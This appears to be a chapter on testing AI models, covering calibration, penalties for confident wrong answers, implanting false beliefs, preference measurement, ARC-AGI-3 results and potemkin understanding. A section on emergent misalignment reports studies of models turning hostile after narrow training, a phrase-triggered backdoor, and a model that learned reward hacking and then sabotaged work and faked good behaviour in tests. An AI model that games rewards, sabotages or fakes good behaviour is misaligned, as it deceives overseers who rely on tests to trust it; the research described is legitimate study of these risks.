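A learner can also have beliefs about its own answers. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the translation system is 80% confident in each of 100 translations. If it is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. The count could differ slightly by chance, but a count of 60 would mean the system was overconfident.

The tester first needs a measure of the model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed each model a question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each label stood for a range of probabilities. "Likely" meant 60–70%, so a calibrated model should be right 60–70% of the time when it chooses that label. A tester can instead use the probability that the model assigns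 to its own answer, or to the word "True" when it sees the answer again. These methods may give different results. Gekhman and colleagues got poor results when they asked for a number, so they used the probability of "True".

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the registrar choose which translations to check. A calibrated system that reports 95% for half its translations and 25% for the rest is also right 60% of the time overall, and she can send the doubtful half to a lawyer.

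### When wrong answers cost points

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right should guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

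Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it on average

p − (1 − p)c

The tester wants the model to answer only when p is above some threshold t, and so sets c = t/(1 − t). The average then becomes

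p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, which must be a slip, since their own formula gives 3. At 0% there is no penalty, as in ordinary marking.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. If one system answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only 50, gets 45 right and says "I don't know" to the rest, ordinary marking puts the first ahead by 60 points to 45. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60 and the second scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30. The registrar needs the ranking with the penalty if a mistranslated headnote does the court far more harm than a missing one.

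Kalai and colleagues say the instructions must state the threshold. Otherwise, the score depends partly on whether the model happens to be as cautious as the tester wants. A stated threshold also lets the tester check calibration without asking the model for a numerical confidence. The tester runs the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and checks that as the threshold rises, the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of those answers right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

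They left open whether existing models behave this way, and the evidence since then is thin. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds failed to teach them to change their behavior with the threshold, and proposes another training method to fix this. Until a model passes such a test, a user who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" has little reason to expect the instruction to work as intended.

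### How deep a belief goes

Repeating a fact is weak evidence of believing it. Researchers have tested this by teaching models false facts, because they then know exactly what a model has learned and when. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false claims such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. They tried three methods: putting the claim in the model's instructions, editing particular weights, and training the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

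They then looked for three signs of a deep belief. First, the model should use the claim in other tasks, so they asked it to write software for an oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Second, the belief should survive a challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked for its real opinion, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Third, the model's internal representation of the claim should resemble its representations of true claims, which they checked with probes.

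Editing a model's weights failed to produce beliefs that it could apply consistently. A model given a claim in its instructions used it in other tasks, and a standard probe for truth classified the claim as true, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Only training on documents produced beliefs that mostly passed all three tests. Asking the trained model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't reliably weaken these beliefs.

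Models' belief in implausible claims remained fragile even after training. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. A tester who set only one of these tasks could have concluded either that the model believed the law or that it didn't, depending on the task.

The standard probe may also have been too easy to pass. Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes to separate the false claims they had taught a smaller model from true ones, and tested each probe on a subject absent from its training. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. They had taught the model true facts in the same way, so the probes could not succeed just by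 recognising artificial documents. But they warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false claims. The documents about false claims contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could detect traces of that.

Training a model separately for every claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to believe any claim that appeared in a marked part of its instructions. They counted a response as a success if it relied on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from. On simple questions about claims that were new to the model, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model still abandoned its claims more readily under pressure than models trained on a single claim.

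The original model's low score does not show that it rejected the claims. When it went along with one, it almost always cited the instructions as its source, and Sutradhar and Roger counted that as a failure. But a speaker can cite a source for a claim and still fully believe it, as a lawyer might when saying "according to the file, the appellant is a woman."

They also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's middle layers while it answered. These words were prominent when the original model dealt with a false claim, but when the trained model did so, they were no more prominent than when it recalled true facts. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model directly for using claims without naming the source, and they acknowledge that rewarding a model for passing a test makes the test harder to trust. They did not train on the internal measurement,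 so it still provided somewhat independent evidence.

A designer who has taught the translation system a statute's new official title can use the same approach. She can check whether the system uses the new title in summaries as well as translations, and whether it keeps using it when a user insists on the old one. She should also test whether users can talk the system out of titles it has always used correctly, because if they can, the problem isn't specific to the new title.

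### What a model would rather have

Researchers usually identify a model's priorities by making it choose between options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped and pooled the answers.

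They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because choices vary, the utility of outcome x is a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit some of the choices, and the tester checks whether they predict the rest.

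The fit was better for larger models. The largest models also had few circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. These occurred in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average.

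Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes with different numbers of lives and calculated how many lives of one kind a model would exchange for another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. This is a reason to infer a model's priorities from many choices rather than ask about them. But the exchange rates come from curves fitted to hypothetical choices between sentences.

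The main objection to these tests is that answers shift with wording and order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites several studies that found such shifts. Swapping the options and pooling the results cancels a preference for "A" but also hides it, so a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent. If a model chooses the parrot every time it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, the pooled figure is 70%, which does not show how much the order mattered. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) also varies the wording, for example by reframing a choice between medical programmes, one of which was first described as saving 100 people.

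Forcing a choice can also create a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked what they preferred, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Many of the preferences in a forced-choice test may therefore be slight leanings. They are probably not pure noise, since noise would produce many more circular preferences and nobody could predict it with 94% accuracy. But even when a utility predicts which of two options a model will choose, the model may not care much about either.

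*Multiple latent orderings* treats circular preferences as a sign that one model contains several consistent rankings, so these preferences may not be noise either. Suppose a model uses the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y equally often. Each ranking is consistent, but the model will choose x over y two thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x. A single utility scale cannot describe such a model, however carefully the tester controls the wording.

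Combining different kinds of choice is more robust. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen tests adapted from economics, because no single test reveals all the preferences the researchers want to measure. Their calculation also allows for the model occasionally picking an option at random, so that these lapses don't count as preferences.

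Most of these choices are answers to questions about imaginary situations. Mazeika and colleagues went a little further by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, well below the accuracy in forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* finds that preferences that predict choices well may still fail to motivate a model.

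The designer of the translation system can instead watch its real decisions. When the system for English and Mizo kept an English legal term, it may have lacked the Mizo word or preferred the English one. She can give such a system a glossary with the missing words. If it still keeps "evidence" in English, she can tell it that the court wants Mizo terms wherever they exist. If it then switches to the Mizo term, it had the word but was following a different priority, which an instruction can change.

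## Testing how a learner learns, transfers and copes with change

Suppose two translation systems both get 80% of headnotes right. One got 40% right a month ago and has improved with every batch of corrections since. The other has stayed at 80% for a year despite thousands of corrections. If parliament rewrites the tax code, the registrar would much rather have the system that is still improving, but she can't tell which one that is from today's scores.

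To measure learning, an evaluator has to test the same learner at several points and record what happened between them. A language model can learn through training, which makes lasting changes to its weights, or from information that builds up in its context window while the weights stay fixed, such as a glossary or a record of its own earlier moves. What it learns from context is lost when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves it.

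### Four measures of learning

Bieger and colleagues provide a notation that simplifies to P(Y after X), the learner's performance on task Y after training on task X. It gives four measures:

- Learning speed is how fast P(X after X) rises with the amount of training on X. An evaluator can also report how much training the learner needs to reach a given level.
- Transfer is how much training on X helps with Y. The simplest version is P(Y after X) minus performance on Y without that training. Another version compares how much training on Y the learner needs with and without X beforehand.
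- Forgetting is P(X after X) minus P(X after X and then Y), or how much worse the learner gets at an old task by learning a new one.
- Robustness is P(Y after X) plotted against the distance between Y and X. Bieger and colleagues call this curve generalization, and speak of robustness mainly when something interferes with the learner, such as noise or a broken component, but the calculation is the same.

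All four require comparing the same learner with different histories. A developer can do this with a model by copying its weights and training each copy on something different. This isn't possible with a human student, because nobody can erase the tax law she has learned and teach her customs law instead.

Robustness is the hardest to measure because there is no general way to quantify how different two tasks are. Developing one would require the task theory that Bieger and colleagues called for in 2016. In the meantime, an evaluator can vary one feature that is easy to measure, such as the amount of noise in the input.

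### An invented example

Here are invented results for a court's translation system. The court trains the system on tax headnotes, then on customs headnotes, and tests it on new headnotes of both kinds after each stage.

| Training so far | Tax headnotes right | Customs headnotes right |
|---|---|---|
| None in either subject | 40% | 45% |
| 400 tax examples | 80% | 57% |
| 400 tax examples, then 150 customs examples | 71% | 80% |
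| 350 customs examples only | not tested | 80% |

If the court requires 80%, the learning speed for tax is the 400 examples the system needs to reach that score. A rival system that starts at 70% would look better before training, but it would need 1,000 examples to reach 80%.

Training on tax also raised the customs score from 45% to 57%, a transfer of 12 points. After that training, the system needed 150 customs examples to reach 80%, 200 fewer than without it. But the tax training took 400 examples, so a court that handles only customs cases should train on customs directly. Bieger and colleagues suggest adding up the training on both tasks in this way to decide whether a preparatory lesson is worthwhile.

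The system's score on tax law then fell from 80% to 71%. If each score came from a separate sample of 100 headnotes, the drop could easily be due to chance. If the system did forget some tax law, the designer can check how many tax examples it needs to get back to 80%. If 30 are enough, most of the knowledge was probably still there.

To test robustness, the designer feeds the system scanned tax headnotes in which the scanner has misread some of the letters. Just after the tax training, the system gets 80% right with no misread letters, 78% with 1% misread, 74% with 2% and 31% with 5%. So the court can use fairly clean scans but should retype bad ones. The designer should also look at what the system does with the bad scans. It might produce fluent but wrong French, or mark the passage as unreadable and ask for a better copy. Both count as failures, but a busy clerk is likely to miss only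 the fluent mistakes.

The average learning speed over many subjects could help the court predict how many examples the learner will need for the next one. Bieger and colleagues warn that this works only if the evaluator corrects for the size and complexity of each task.

### Learning a game without being told the rules

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out the rules by trying things. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers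 only how to reply.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, so they test transfer within a game. The games are scored separately, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether playing one game helps with the next, or whether the player forgets anything.

An action is anything that affects the game. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), and it never takes the player back to an earlier level. Thinking does not count, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points.

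The foundation compares the model's actions with those of people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. The foundation caps the credit for beating people so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the result. It also stops a model that has used five times as many actions as the person.

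Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. It is debatable which model learned more, so a designer would want to see completion and efficiency separately.

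The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation kept only games that met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among only the people who completed it, so matching it is harder than matching an average person.

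### From under 1% to nearly 100% in six months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. This changed quickly, as the scores of OpenAI's models show.

| Model | When reported | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Official | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Official | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Official | 7.8% |
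| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two Astra scores come from the same 55 games, which the foundation keeps off the internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the harnesses differ mainly in what information they retain for the model. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps the notes the model writes but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long.

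OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much text produced. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support its finding.

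Memory seems to matter more than reasoning. ARC Prize found that with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its private reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at the lowest, and 35.2% with no private reasoning. It is strange that Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

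The Standard score is fairer for comparing models because every model gets the same help. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general system should manage with that help. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get, since OpenAI uses similar settings in its products. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading, yet many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake.

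In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain of 0.1 percentage points over the 99.9% scored with the Provider Adapter, but 37.3 points over the 62.7% scored with the Standard harness.

### What the game scores measure

Much of the difficulty behind the low scores of March 2026 seems to have come from the grids, not from an inability to learn the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official leaderboard, averaged 29 steps per level on these versions, compared with 47 for people. This evidence is limited to five games, and the rewritten versions were not exact copies because some of the original puzzles are inherently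 spatial.

The foundation disagrees that seeing the grids was the problem. It points to a variant of one game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. The model must have been able to read the grid, at least with that help. But the researchers had built the harness using three of the public games, and in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. So the harness contributed some human knowledge of what these games are like, which didn't always transfer.

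Efficiency was no longer a problem by September, when Astra, using the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they could finish a game. If the finding is right, counting actions adds less information than the benchmark's designers hoped.

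Astra is much less cost-efficient than people. Its best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it.

The scores also don't show how different the games were from what Astra was trained on. In the notation above, ARC-AGI-3 measures P(Y after X), where Y is a new game and X is everything the model has trained on, which outsiders cannot see. Developers could train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the secret ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning without being told it. For this reason, the foundation deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones,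 but developers can still train models on games of the same general type. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's result amounts to human-level general intelligence, and notes that real life is much less tidy than games with fixed rules and a definite end.

### One model teaching another

The learner in ARC-AGI-3 has to find everything out alone. In *AI Pedagogy*, Patania, Annese and colleagues (2025) studied learning from a teacher. They gave one copy of GPT-4o a table of alien species, with features such as diet and habitat, and had it teach another copy. The species were invented, so the pupil could not already know about them.

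After the lesson, the pupil played Twenty Questions. It saw the names of eight species and had to identify a secretly chosen one by asking yes-or-no questions about its features. If every question ruled out half of the remaining species, three questions would be enough.

A third copy of GPT-4o, which had the complete table in its instructions, needed seven questions on average. Pupils needed fewer when the teacher explained the general categories before the species (5.15) or alternated between explaining and answering the pupil's questions (5.30). A pupil that could learn only by asking questions needed 12.80.

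Pupils could beat a model that was given all the answers, perhaps because the teacher's explanation was easier to use than the table. The pupils were also working from a text, since the lesson stayed in their context during the game and their weights never changed. The experiment is good evidence that presentation matters, but weaker evidence that conversation does, because in one of the two best methods the pupil only listened.

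Patania, Annese and colleagues added a test of recall in *Teaching LLMs Naturally* (2026). The pupil had to write down as many of 50 facts as it could (five features for each of ten species). The researchers compared ten teaching methods on one set of species, then tested four of those methods on three sets.

| Teaching method | Facts recalled, first set | Average over three sets |
|---|---|---|
| General categories first | 49.4 | 46.5 |
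| Explanation, with pauses for the pupil's questions | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Pupil's questions only | 22.6 | 25.2 |
| Individual species first | 0.2 | 20.9 |

The last row shows the risk of judging a method by one lesson. Starting with individual species looked useless on the first set, but averaged 20.9 facts over three sets, with a standard deviation of 25.8. In the first comparison, each method had only one lesson. The pupil tried to recall the facts five times, but those attempts show only how much its recall varies after that lesson. Another lesson by the same method might have gone quite differently.

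Patania and colleagues also found that pupils who recalled more facts were not noticeably better at Twenty Questions (the correlation across the ten methods was −0.04). They compare this to the difference between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. They may be right, but ten methods are too few to establish it. The usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.66 to 0.60, so recall could help a lot or even do harm.

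A safer conclusion is that testing recall doesn't show whether a pupil can use what it knows. The pupil that learned only by asking questions recalled fewer than half the facts on the first set, yet no clear difference was found between its play and that of the model with the full table. In the 2025 experiment, the same teaching method had clearly produced worse play. A teacher who wants a pupil to use its knowledge should therefore test that directly, preferably after more than one lesson.

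### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Adaptivity and robustness are emergent properties in the sense of Bieger and colleagues. Since 2022, many researchers have used "emergent" in another sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applied it to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In a test of arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but the score rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters. Extending the curve for the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. These curves compare models of different sizes, so they are not learning curves for a single learner.

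Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the tester gives credit only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, the expected score is

p¹⁰

As p rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises from 0.1% to only 11%, then reaches 60% when p is 95%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the improvement looked gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, both of which give a question full credit or none.

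Small tests add to the illusion. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems, the same score as a model that can't solve any.

This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until text prediction reached a certain quality, then began to improve, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models tended to either learn the skill or miss it, with few in between, and larger models were more likely to learn it. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump, even though the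 chance of learning the skill rose gradually with size.

The two sides also care about partly different things. A forecaster wants a measure that changes smoothly, so that results from small models give some indication of how large ones will perform. The registrar cares whether a whole headnote is right. A translation with nine correct words out of ten may be worthless to her, so for her the jump is real, whatever causes it. A tester can serve both by recording partial credit and the number of completely correct answers.

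### Narrow training with broad effects

A designer who trains the translation system on customs headnotes will probably think to check whether it still translates tax headnotes, but is less likely to check whether it has become hostile to people.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated questions. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions.

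The code alone did not cause the change. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. This version gave hostile answers mainly to requests containing the phrase, so someone who repeated the old tests without knowing the phrase could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

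Turner, Soligo and colleagues got similar effects in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Some of these models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

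In these experiments, researchers chose bad examples on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned rewards. As it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage work and to fake good behaviour in tests that had nothing to do with the cheating. Ordinary safety training based on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools, which a tester who repeated only the conversational tests would have missed.

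In the notation above, these are all cases of P(Y after X) where Y seems to have nothing to do with X. They are a reason not to rely on intuition about which tasks are close together. Bieger and colleagues want a learner that adapts its behaviour to new situations while keeping the core of its values. Testing only the trained skill cannot show whether the learner has done both.

After any training, the designer should therefore repeat three sets of tests: on the new task, on the old tasks, and on behaviour that the training was not supposed to affect. To limit the work, she can run a small, broad selection after every change and the full set before release. A system that keeps learning during use has no release date to prompt a new test, so the court would have to test it at regular intervals and keep a copy of the last version that passed in case it needs to go back.

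## How few questions can show that a concept is understood

Repeating so many tests is expensive, so the designer wants a few questions that can show whether her system has a particular concept. Teachers rely on such questions. A game theory exam includes only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, yet most people accept a good mark as proof that the student understands the subject.

### Why a short exam can work for people

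*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, a haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Hardly anyone thinks the number depends on the poem's subject, with seven syllables for frogs and nine for snow, so an examiner can ignore that possibility and many others like it.

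To make this precise, let X be all the texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. If H is the set of interpretations that people might hold, a keystone set S is a smallest set of texts for which

if f is in H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

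A person who labels every text in S correctly therefore cannot hold any of the usual misconceptions.

This guarantee doesn't cover interpretations outside H. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that keystone sets work for language models if models and people can hold the same interpretations. A tester needs only a weaker condition, that no model holds a wrong interpretation that passes the keystone questions. When a model does hold one, they call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages, and each text that the model gets wrong is a potemkin.

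### The same concept with two, three or ten questions

Suppose the concept is "5 or more", for whole numbers from 1 to 10. The tester names a number and the learner says whether it belongs.

If the learner can hold only thresholds ("this number and everything above it"), two questions are enough. A yes to 5 means the threshold is 5 or lower, and a no to 4 means it is higher than 4.

If the learner can interpret the concept as any interval, such as "from 5 to 8", those two answers fix only the lower end. The upper end could be anywhere from 5 to 10, which leaves five wrong interpretations. A yes to 10 eliminates all five.

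If the learner's concept could be any set of the ten numbers, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible interpretations. Two answers leave 2^8 = 256, and 255 of these are wrong. One of the wrong ones is "divisible by 5", which also gives the right answer for 10. Each further question halves the number of interpretations left, so the tester has to ask about all ten numbers to be certain.

| What the learner can hold | Wrong interpretations that pass the questions about 4 and 5 | Questions needed |
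|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0 | 2 |
| Intervals | 5 | 3 |
| Any set of numbers | 255 | 10 |

A French teacher makes a similar assumption when she tests whether a pupil can choose between *savoir* and *connaître*. She might expect a pupil who gets it wrong to follow one of three rules: always use *savoir*, always use *connaître*, or use *connaître* only for people. Two sentences exclude all three. "I know that she left" needs *savoir*, which excludes always using *connaître*, and "I know this town" needs *connaître*, which excludes the other two rules. A translation system could get both sentences right and still write *savoir* before "this lawyer". A pupil is unlikely to do this, so the teacher has no reason to test for it.

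### What learning theory adds

Learning theorists had already studied this problem from the teacher's side. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) asked how few labelled examples a learner needs from a teacher to identify a concept. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that fits only one concept in a given class. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) credits two other groups with introducing the idea independently.

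A keystone set is a teaching set for the correct interpretation, within the class of interpretations that people might hold. A tester asks the learner for the labels instead of supplying them, as a teacher would.

Goldman and Kearns define the teaching dimension of a class C as the length of the shortest teaching set for the concept in C that is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c)

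The teaching dimension is 2 for thresholds on the numbers 1 to 10. It is 4 for intervals that contain at least one number, because "from 5 to 7" needs four examples (4, 5, 7 and 8).

Even some simple concepts take many questions to test for. Suppose a learner's concept includes either all ten numbers or all but one of them. To confirm that it includes all ten, the tester has to ask about every number, because each question rules out only one possible exception. But if the tester already knows there is an exception, a single "no" from the learner identifies it. Goldman and Kearns proved more generally that if a class of N concepts has a teaching dimension of N − k, removing one particular concept reduces the dimension to k or less.

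A rule without exceptions is therefore about the hardest thing to test if the learner might have one arbitrary exception. The registrar often wants to test such a rule, for example whether the system always translates a certain legal term correctly. If any of infinitely many sentences could be the exception, no finite exam can rule one out. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) counts a teaching problem as solvable only if its teaching dimension is finite.

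Goldman and Kearns also show that finding the shortest teaching set is a covering problem. Each question eliminates some of the wrong interpretations, and the tester wants the fewest questions that together eliminate all of them. This gives the tester a practical way to write a short test if she can list the wrong interpretations. A teacher testing people can draw on years of marking to make this list, but nobody has such a list for a new model.

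### Models that define a concept and misapply it

To test models for potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone for each concept. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept, graded the 224 definitions themselves, and found 94.2% of them correct.

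Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In classification, it said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The literary and game theory examples were half genuine and half false. For the biases, the model judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists supplied the official answers.
- In generation, it produced an instance that met extra requirements. For a literary technique, it might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
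- In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. The published overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The conference version of the paper gives 0.44 for classification, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.

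Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for classification so that guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. So 0.55 means the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong. The other two rates are not doubled.

| Model | Published classification rate | Wrong classifications | Failed generations | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
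| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |

There is a reasonable argument for doubling the error rate. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, and it gets 28% of the questions wrong, it must have guessed on about 55% of them. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe the rate as the percentage of questions that a model answers incorrectly, which is not true of the doubled figures. Doubling also makes classification look like the hardest task, although classification had the lowest error rate of the three tasks.

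In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that they don't.

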